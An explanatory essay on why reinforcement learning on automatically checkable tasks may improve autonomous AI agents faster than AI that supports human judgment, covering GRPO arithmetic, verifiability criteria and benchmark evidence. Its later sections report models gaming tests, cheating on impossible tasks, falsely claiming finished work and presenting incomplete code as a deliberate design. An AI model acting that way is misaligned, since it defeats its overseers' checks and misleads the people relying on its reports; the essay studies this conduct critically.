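# Why reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favors autonomous agents over tools that support human judgment

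## Reward training, agents and judgment support: the terms and the argument

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after a first stage of training in which a model learns language and general knowledge by predicting text. Much of this later training now uses checkable tasks, which a program can score quickly, cheaply and reliably without a person's opinion. The usual example is writing code that has to pass a set of tests, and another is solving mathematics problems with known answers.

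Some writers on AI think this choice of tasks improves systems that act by themselves much more than systems that help a person think. The tasks that a program can check, they argue, are mostly tasks that an AI can do alone, and nobody has an automated test for good advice. If they are right, AI help with hard decisions will trail AI that writes software, even if developers and their customers would have preferred the reverse.

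### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and picking one at random according to those probabilities. The model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine the probabilities. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes REINFORCE, one of the earliest rules for adjusting them. The model produces several answers to the same prompt. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward and multiplies the result by the change in weights that would make that answer more likely. Answers with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely. Subtracting the baseline steadies training, because estimates from a few samples vary a lot.

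The rule is the same wherever the reward comes from, but the two main methods get the reward from different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people, who typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. (In the usual formula, a difference of 1 means about 73%.) The language model then trains against the reward model, which can score far more answers than the raters could read. The reward in RLHF is therefore predicted approval, and a wrong answer that raters tend to like will score well.

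Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human raters with a program. A script compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or a test suite runs the model's code. Tests have gaps, and a model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. But the score costs little and is quick to produce, and flattery doesn't affect it.

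### One update, worked through

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, can train a model using only a pass-or-fail score for each attempt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task and five pass all the tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.484. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, for each pass and (0 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about −1.29, for each failure. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the passing attempts and lowers it for every token in the failing ones, in proportion to these advantages. Practical versions also limit how much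 a single update can change the model.

The sizes depend on how hard the task is for the model at that moment:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | none | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks at the edge of what the model can do, and they need new ones as it improves.

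Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group of attempts on the same scale, whatever caused the differences within the group. If raters score eight pieces of advice between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the scores differ only because of the raters' moods, the advantages will still be about as large as those that separate working code from broken code. The update will then push the model just as strongly, but in a random direction. This noise averages out over enough groups, but that takes many more ratings.

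### Agents, judgment support and augmentation

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human decision between them. For example, someone uses an agent when they tell an AI system to book a train to Lyon for under 100 euros and next hear from it when the ticket arrives. Zhang and colleagues formalize this idea in their survey. When developers train a model on preferences, an episode has a single step, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets one score. An agent's episode has many steps. The agent observes only part of its surroundings, and it can call tools, such as search, as well as write text. It earns a reward for completing the task, and sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way. Passing unit tests is one of the survey's examples of such a reward.

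Judgment support is AI help that improves a person's decisions or understanding. For example, a woman with a job offer in another city might ask an AI system what she has failed to consider. Either taking the job or turning it down could be a good result.

Augmentation is the wider category, covering any use of AI that increases what a person can do while leaving the decision to that person. A translator who works from a machine's draft but decides on the final wording of each sentence is using AI this way. Automation is the opposite, as when her publisher prints the draft unread. These terms all describe uses of AI, and the same model can be used in all these ways. A claim that "agents" improve faster than "judgment support" therefore means that models are improving faster at one kind of work than at the other.

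In the survey's scheme, tool calls can change the state of the environment, while text leaves it unchanged. This is a sensible simplification for training an agent. But advice consists of text, and its value lies in what a person does after reading it, which the scheme doesn't count as a change.

### Who makes the argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a long-standing writer on AI safety, makes a broad version of the argument. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that he has warned for several years that AI could be "differentially bad at philosophy and long-horizon strategy", meaning bad relative to its progress elsewhere. One reason he gives is that AI training needs either massive amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and these fields lack both. The other is that people understand too little of metaphilosophy, roughly the question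 of what makes philosophical reasoning good. He expects AI to accelerate mathematics, coding, science, technology and the manipulation of people much more.

Besides a lag, Dai worries that AI systems could slow philosophy and strategy down in absolute terms if they are better at producing plausible arguments and convincing people of them than at making real progress. He thinks AI companies will probably work by default on "operational" strategy, the planning that goes into concrete tasks, while strategy at the highest levels is more likely to be neglected. Agents need operational strategy, but a head of government who wants advice needs a good deal of the high-level kind.

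Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a narrower claim in *AI for AI for Epistemics*. It lists access to ground truth, meaning independent facts against which to compare an output, among the things that will hold back AI tools for "epistemics", its word for how people work out what is true. Coding agents are so good partly because developers have excellent access to ground truth about what works. Forethought considers forecasting accuracy fairly easy to assess too. A conceptual clarification is hard to assess because a reader may find it satisfying even if it clarifies nothing.

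These are informed opinions, and neither Dai nor Forethought backs them with a measurement. Dai offers a prediction with reasons attached, and Forethought's remark about coding agents is an aside in a list of future bottlenecks. Nor does either of them lay out the steps from the reward to the conclusion. A version with all the steps in it would run:

1. Reinforcement learning improves a model most easily on tasks whose results a program can check.
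2. Most of those tasks are ones that an AI can do without a person.
3. The value of judgment support has no reward that is fast, cheap and clean.
4. Developers put their effort where they can measure progress.

Therefore agents improve faster than judgment support.

Without premise 2, the training would still favor checkable work, but there would be no reason to expect this to favor agents. Premise 4 could sustain the gap even if premise 3 were false, because a good reward for advice might be possible without anyone having bothered to build it.

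### What would count against each premise

The GRPO arithmetic fairly supports premise 1, that checkable tasks are the easiest to train on. The premise would matter less if models had improved about as fast on uncheckable work as on code and mathematics. This could happen through transfer, in which training on some tasks improves performance on others that nobody trained. For example, a model that has learned to check its steps in a proof might also check them in a legal argument. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, a Substack essay, makes a similar concession, crediting RLVR with the ability to hold a long argument together and check its steps, both of which open-ended research involves.

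The essay's main suspicion is that RLVR also transfers negatively, damaging open-ended thinking. It may narrow the range of ideas a model produces and make its prose harder to follow. It may also teach the model to stop admitting uncertainty, because answering "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. The essay cites OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, which made up answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, against 16% for its predecessor o1. This is consistent with the scoring explanation, but it is weak evidence because the two models differ in more than their amount of RLVR, and inventing facts about people is quite different from doing philosophy badly. The essay's author knows of nobody who has compared the open-ended work of model versions trained with different amounts of each kind of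 training.

The reason for premise 2, that checkable tasks are mostly ones an AI can do alone, is that involving people in training takes a lot of their time. One pass over 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each, is 8,000 attempts. If each attempt took ten minutes of someone's time, the pass would take more than 1,300 hours of human work, and a training run makes many passes. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer tasks that don't involve a person. The premise would be weaker if there were many tasks whose output is a judgment that a program can score. Forecasting looks like such a task, because a forecaster states a probability and a formula can score it once the outcome is known. The premise would also be weaker if there were a way to score a person and an AI system on joint work that took little human time.

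The woman with the job offer illustrates premise 3. It may take five years to learn whether she chose well. Somebody would have to find her and ask, and her answer would reflect both the quality of the advice and her luck in her new city. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes cases in which the wait was far longer. When Copernicus published in 1543, his model of the planets was less accurate than Ptolemy's, so a program that graded theories on their predictions would have scored Ptolemy's higher. A moving Earth implies a shift in the apparent positions of stars, which nobody measured until 1838.

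Waiting for the outcome does not always show whether the reasoning was good either. In 1846 Le Verrier explained an irregularity in the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had calculated. Astronomers explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by supposing a planet they called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and general relativity accounted for the anomaly in 1915. The same reasoning would have earned a reward of 1 for Neptune and 0 for Vulcan. The essay on Patel's site concludes that developers cannot easily train a model on big conceptual advances. This supports premise 3 by analogy, but it also weakens the contrast with agents, because an AI scientist working entirely alone would lack the same reward.

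To refute premise 3, someone would have to find a way of scoring advice that is quick, inexpensive and in agreement with how decisions later turn out. That agreement would also have to hold after a model is trained on the score, which is harder than it may look. As Forethought points out, people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether an explanation has clarified anything. A model trained on what they find helpful could therefore easily become more persuasive instead of more accurate.

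Premise 4 is a claim about where AI companies put their effort. *What's important in AI for epistemics* gives one reason to believe it, which is that a good benchmark (a standard test that lets developers compare models) can raise capabilities over a long period by inspiring work to beat it. The premise would be less plausible if developers invested heavily and successfully in qualities they cannot measure, or if they had known about a good benchmark for decision support for years and ignored it. Ignoring such a benchmark would suggest that money or habit influences them more than measurement does.

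### Slower today, or slower by nature

The conclusion that agents improve faster than judgment support has a weak form and a strong form, and people who state it do not always say which they mean. The weak form is that judgment support improves more slowly given the data, benchmarks and effort that exist today. The strong form is that the nature of advice makes judgment support improve more slowly, and no realistic amount of data or effort would change that.

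The weak conclusion requires premise 3 to hold only for the rewards that developers have now, and premise 4 explains why they have so few for advice. The strong conclusion requires premise 3 to hold for any reward that developers could have. Premise 4 doesn't support that broader claim, because developers can change what they measure.

Much of what Forethought says favors the weak form. It says that two years earlier, the quality of the underlying models was the main obstacle to better epistemic tools. A lack of development work has since become a bigger obstacle than it was, and Forethought is "pretty confident" that developers could build a number of very useful applications with current models but have not done so. If so, part of the present gap is due to neglect. But the same article could also support a stronger claim. Most tools can become somewhat useful by relying on the general good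 sense of the underlying model, and the shortage of ground truth starts to hurt when developers try to make a tool very good. They can then use human judgment instead, but it becomes disproportionately expensive as AI takes over the rest of the development work. The gap could therefore widen even if AI advice becomes good.

Dai's position is also weaker than it sounds. He wants to pause AI development and use the time to fix the problem, which would make little sense if nobody could fix it. When Forethought interviewed him for *Could AI help solve philosophy*, one of the listed questions was whether it is "inevitable" that the wisdom of the leading AI systems will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, math and science. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable but still gives reasons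 to think AI could do philosophy well, though he doesn't claim this is guaranteed.

Dai has also raised a consideration that points the other way, though he is unsure what follows from it. AI might speed up strategic and philosophical thinking much more than science and technology, because science and technology may end up waiting for experimental results and such thinking seemingly would not. This is compatible with his warning. Philosophy supplies very little of the feedback a model needs to acquire a skill, but using the skill mostly doesn't require feedback, as laboratory work does. If developers did find a way to train good strategic judgment, its effects could therefore arrive quickly.

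## What makes a task cheap to train on

How much feedback a task supplies depends on several properties, and a task can have some of them without the others. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, lists five in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a developer can check many solutions at once.
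- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how far the task has these properties, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Verifiability has no unit of measurement, so "proportional" can only mean that more verifiable tasks are easier to train on. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he points out that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have every property except the graded reward, because a benchmark without the others would struggle to become popular. That leaves very few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

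Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, asks in *Verifiability* how far an AI can "practice" a task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). Much of this overlaps with Wei's list, but resetting is a separate requirement. A developer can restore a broken program to its original state thousands of times, but a woman who has moved to another city can't go back to the day before she decided. Karpathy thinks AI may still improve at tasks that fail these conditions, either by generalizing from other training, which he hopes for but doesn't count on, or by imitation, which he considers weaker.

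The table applies both lists to four tasks: fixing a bug in a program that comes with tests, answering a competition mathematics problem, advising the woman with the job offer, and criticizing a policy memo, such as one proposing free buses in a mid-sized city. The entries are rough judgments.

| Property | Bug with tests | Competition answer | Which job to take | Critique of a memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
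| Objective truth | Yes, as far as the tests go | Yes | Partly: it depends on what she wants | Partly: on facts, less on priorities |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Under a second | Months to years | Perhaps an hour of an expert's time |
| Scale | Limited by computers | Limited by computers | Limited by people facing the choice | Limited by experts |
| Low noise | Good if the tests are thorough | Very good for the answer, less so for the reasoning | Poor: luck matters a lot | Fair at best: experts disagree |
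| Graded reward | Share of tests passed | Right or wrong only | Possible, by asking how satisfied she is | Possible, by ranking critiques |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | No | Cheap to write, expensive to grade |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes, with an answer key | No automated score for the outcome | No automated score that experts generally accept |

The critique does better than the job recommendation, which does badly on almost every criterion. A model can write a thousand critiques of the same memo, and an expert can start ranking them the same afternoon, but critique still lacks a cheap grader. So judgment support isn't uniformly hard to train, and I expect critique to be easier than advice about someone's life.

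### The difference in volume

A calculation with invented inputs illustrates how much speed and scale matter. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 checkers in parallel and each takes 10 seconds to grade an attempt. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each checker grades 8,640 attempts a day and together they grade 8.64 million. Suppose also that 10,000 people are acting on a model's advice at any one time, and that each result takes 180 days to arrive. That gives 10,000 / 180, or about 56 results a day. The checkers therefore produce roughly 155,000 times as many results per day.

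Checking may take longer than ten seconds for harder tasks. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports theorem-proving experiments in which the graphics processor sat nearly idle while an ordinary processor verified each step of the proof. If each check took ten minutes, the 1,000 checkers would grade 144,000 attempts a day, and the ratio would fall to about 2,600.

The developer could also narrow the ratio by spending money to reach more advisees. Ten million advisees would produce about 56,000 results a day, but the first would still take 180 days to arrive. Suppose that one update of the model uses eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. The checkers in the original example can grade those 8,000 attempts in 80 seconds, so checking alone would allow more than 1,000 updates a day, each based on attempts by the latest version of the model. If each update from advice also had to use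 results from the latest version, the developer could make only about two updates a year. More frequent updates would have to use the mistakes of an older version.

### What "hard to verify" covers

*How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on tasks "that aren't verifiable". His examples are planning a mission to Mars, making a scientific discovery like CRISPR (a gene-editing method) and writing a novel. These are hard to check for different reasons. Testing the Mars plan would be enormously expensive and take years. A laboratory can test a gene-editing method, but not in seconds. Readers can finish a novel in a week, but they may still disagree about its quality long afterward.

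Cost is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because a developer with enough money can buy more laboratory time or computing. Money also helps when only experts can check the work, as long as there are more experts to hire. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* notes that someone who asks an open-ended question cannot easily check the outcome. Hiring a second expert may help, but the developer needs a reason to trust that expert too.

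Delay is harder to overcome. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A developer can wait, use past cases with known results, or find an early sign that predicts the later result. Weight after six weeks, for example, is useful only if it predicts health after ten years. Collecting more results averages out noise, but not a bias that affects all of them. People may also follow advice only in part, which makes its effects harder to measure.

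A task can also be hard to check because nobody has clearly stated its goal. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" if the goal is unclear, or if it is hard to tell whether a known goal has been reached. An unclear goal is sometimes easy to fix, because the model can ask about it. If the woman says that she mainly wants to pay off her debts within three years, the recommendation becomes much easier to grade.

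What remains is disagreement that no further information would settle. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a formal way to separate it from the rest. Let *H(Y)* be the total uncertainty about the right output, and *I(X;Y)* the part of it that the prompt removes. The "reliability ceiling" is then

*R\** = *I(X;Y)* / *H(Y)*,

and no model that sees only the prompt can exceed it. The shortfall, 1 − *R\**, is the sum of a resolvable gap, which more information could close, and a subjective gap, where the missing information has no fixed value.

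Suppose the woman could accept the job, decline it, ask for more pay or ask for more time, and each is equally likely to be the right recommendation before she describes her situation. That is 2 bits of uncertainty. If her description rules out two of the options, it removes 1 of the 2 bits, so the ceiling is 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is resolvable if her bank balance would decide between the other two options, and subjective if the choice would still depend on judgments with no settled answer, even with every relevant fact available.

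Majumdar calls a task "ideally verifiable" if more information would close the whole gap, as with medical diagnosis, and classes open-ended advice as "unverifiable". That seems too hasty for advice to a particular person. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable, and a model can also ask about the woman's wish to live near her parents. Some of the gap may remain, because she may not know what she wants. But a ceiling below 1 doesn't show that today's models are close to it. Majumdar also finds that the best models' scores on most writing benchmarks cluster well below the maximum, while the top scores on mathematics benchmarks with similar clustering are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, though graders who rarely give full marks would produce the same pattern.

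Some subjective qualities are cheap to check. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists whether a joke is funny and whether an image looks good among the things that are cheap to verify. He distinguishes properties whose ground truth is human judgment, which people can supply cheaply, from those whose ground truth is in the world, which are expensive to check. Advice has both kinds of property. The woman can say at once whether a recommendation was clear and considerate, but not whether it was right. Developers can therefore score advice quickly and cheaply, but that score doesn't measure the property they need, which is whether the advice was right.

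### Making a check in advance

A developer can often make a task checkable by doing some work first, which Wei calls front-loading. A Sudoku needs none, because anyone can test a completed grid against the rules. For a competition problem, somebody has to prepare an answer key beforehand. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that a program cannot verify the final answer without already having the correct one, and that working it out is almost as hard as solving the problem. The essay calls the answer key "privileged information" because the checker has it during training but the model will not have it later.

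Similarly, reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but a programmer can write a thorough set of tests once and run it on any number of attempts. A script with an answer key can also grade factual questions instantly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, finds that verifying a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model has little to gain from checking itself.

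For some tasks, checking an answer gets easier relative to finding one as the task gets harder. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compares how many times models use tools, such as web search, to find the answer to a research question and to verify a proposed answer. Verification takes fewer tool uses on most of these tasks, and the difference grows with difficulty. This suits developers, who need ever harder tasks.

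An answer key is less useful than a check the model can run itself. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an article on software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, notes that easy checks help at two stages. AI companies can train on the task, and later the AI can write tests, see what fails and keep correcting its work. The article compares these software tasks with tasks that developers can easily check but the AI cannot, and with tasks that are harder for anyone to check. In the article's assessment, losing the AI's own ability to check makes a much bigger difference than also losing the developer's easy check. If that is right, answer keys for questions of judgment would help models learn but would not give them the advantage a coding agent gets from running tests as it works.

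Developers could also make part of the memo task checkable by putting a false cost estimate into the free-bus memo and rewarding critiques that find it. This reward would be quick and objective, and it would train a model to spot errors, but it would teach the model much less about whether free buses are the best use of the city's money. A rubric reward, in which an AI judge marks the critique against a written list of criteria, could cover more of the task, but it would be limited by the quality of the criteria and the judge.

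Which checks exist therefore depends partly on which ones developers choose to build. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of one of his later talks, reports that he thinks everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order. It also attributes GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to what the developer chose to put into training. Both remarks fit the weak form of the argument, in which judgment support lags for now, better than the strong form.

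### Easy to check, hard to solve

The verifier's law has limits. One example is prime factorization, the task of finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. A computer can check a proposed answer very quickly, even when the number has hundreds of digits. But nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor such numbers in general, and widely used forms of encryption depend on that difficulty.

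Factoring is hard to train on partly because a wrong answer gives almost no hint about the right one. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. The guess 3 × 2,683 gives 8,049, which is off by only 2, but neither factor is right. The guess 83 × 89 has one correct factor but gives 7,387, which is off by 664. A reward based on how close the product is to 8,051 would therefore favor the worse guess. Checking each factor separately would help little, because a model that has found one of the two factors can get the other by division.

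Factorization meets every criterion on Wei's list except a graded reward. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples to produce one, which works if the model sometimes succeeds. With very large numbers, every attempt is likely to fail, so the average is 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Starting with small numbers would produce some successes, but nobody knows a shortcut that a model could learn from them and keep using as the numbers grow. A model could instead write a program that runs the best known algorithm, but it would then be limited by that algorithm.

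Later models can sometimes make progress on a task that earlier models failed on every attempt. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models spanning three years of progress on the same research-reproduction task. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, but finer measurement showed a predictable trend across the models. Because an attempt to reproduce research can be partly correct, a developer can notice progress and reward it before any model completes the task.

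Whether factorization refutes Wei's law depends on what "possible to solve" means. A computer can factor any number given enough time, so on a literal reading the law predicts that AI will solve the task. If the phrase means "possible with a realistic amount of computing", factorization doesn't refute the law, but the law becomes less useful as a forecast, because often nobody knows in advance which unsolved problems qualify. Premise 1 requires only the weaker claim that checkable tasks are easier to train on than comparable tasks without a check. Even a perfect method of scoring strategic advice might do little to improve a model whose attempts were all equally bad.

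## Whether progress has followed checkability

If reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, models should have improved faster on those tasks than on others. Their rapid improvement at code and mathematics is easy to document. Progress on hard-to-check work is much harder to measure, because measuring it requires some way to score the work.

### Code and mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 to 97.6%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set in between, cutting it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the correction can't account for most of a rise that large.

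For software, the best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

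These figures are less exact than they look. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate used, and for the same model it falls from 12 hours at 50% to about 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the fitted curve makes a steady exponential trend almost inevitable, since a new model that solves one more task will land on that trend.

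Still, even 5 hours is 75 times GPT-4's 4 minutes. The more important limit for premise 1, which Lee points out, is that the tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, so the horizon is weak evidence about work that isn't. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is one commentator's reading of company data, and real work differs from benchmark tasks in many ways besides how easily a program can check it.

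### Research and other work that is hard to check

METR has begun to measure some of this work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of skills that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some of the models' other capabilities kept improving exponentially. These are measurements, though the first depends on the opinions of METR's own researchers. They show that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but one round of results can't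 show whether the gap is widening.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed AI agents' engineering and judgment within the same projects. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

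The agents did all the engineering. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors' but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

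The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and may have preferred those. No human team worked under the same six-day limit, so the scores don't show how much worse the agents did than people would have. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. A similar setup had earlier built and released an iPhone app by itself, which suggests that the agent software was not the main problem.

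*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026) is a different and weaker kind of evidence, since it describes one expert's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt reports that the models often oversold their work, skipped difficult parts and claimed to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It presented the unfinished conversion as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

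On conceptual and writing tasks, Greenblatt finds that the models barely seem to try. His overall impression is that AIs' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than the work itself. He guesses that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. If he is right, developers do train on such tasks, but the reward partly teaches the model to appear successful. This is worse than having no reward, because more training could make the problem harder to notice.

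Greenblatt points out that he makes trouble likely by giving AIs very hard tasks and letting them run for a long time without supervision. He also gives about a 70% chance that the behavior will be much rarer within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty. He thinks it will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't help check the work, which would include a lot of advice.

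### Other explanations for the gap

Code may have improved most because AI companies put more money and data into it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the accelerating trend, notes that the measure covers only coding tasks, on which the companies concentrate. If a company spent most of its budget on code, code would improve most even if advice were just as easy to train. This explanation partly restates the original argument, because one reason to invest in code is that programs can check it. But code also sells well and saves AI companies' own engineers time, and those reasons to invest in it would remain even if advice could be tested perfectly.

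A second possibility is that the lagging tasks are harder. Difficulty matters even when checking is automatic. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where ideas can be checked by timing the training run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 improved on a recent record by only about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while two older models made no real progress. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each percent of improvement, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain.

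Difficulty can also produce the dishonesty that Greenblatt describes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Programs can check code, so a lack of checks can't fully explain why models oversell their work.

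Task length is a less convincing explanation than difficulty. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. They tested it on SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large software projects that would take experts up to 400 hours each by the benchmark's estimates. The model completed 1 project before the training and 5 after it, although none of the training tasks were on that scale. Scoring a philosophical argument presumably takes a person much less than 400 hours, but models still lag behind people at it.

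Finally, a task may look impossible to check only because current models are so bad at it. The 12-model reproduction test showed a steady trend only when the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. When attempts were simply judged as passing or failing, almost all failed until GPT-5. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful could hide similar progress, because "useful" is also a yes-or-no verdict.

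With pass-or-fail scoring, a model that has a 10% chance of passing a task will fail all eight attempts in a group 43% of the time (0.9^8), which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. Mehta and colleagues instead set the reward to the share of requested checks that an attempt passes, so 3 out of 12 earns 0.25. On tasks that modify existing software, the reward drops to zero if the attempt breaks anything that worked before. This explanation is therefore strong for research and engineering but weaker for advice, because somebody must be able to list what a good answer contains. The 14 requirements existed in principle in 2023, when no model could meet them all. It's less clear that such a list exists for whether a woman should move to another city.

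### Does training on mathematics and code transfer?

The main objection to the whole argument is that skills may transfer. If training on mathematics and code also made models better advisers, a separate reward for advice would be unnecessary.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an early controlled test in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers or by imitation of a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 27.7 to 53.8. It also raised the average on four tests outside mathematics and formal reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, from 45.7 to 53.2. The two models trained by imitation fell to 21.1 and 29.0 on those four tests.

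The average score on four other reasoning tests, including science questions, coding and planning, rose from about 30 to about 51. (The paper gives the average as 60, but its four scores average 51.) Roughly two-thirds of that gain came from a single planning test, on which the starting model scored only 10.7. Scores that low can mean a model doesn't answer in the expected form, so part of the improvement may not be better reasoning. The result was still good evidence that RLVR on mathematics doesn't have to damage other skills.

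*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) questioned whether RLVR adds any ability. The researchers let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. RLVR-trained models solved more problems than their base models when allowed one attempt, but fewer when allowed many.

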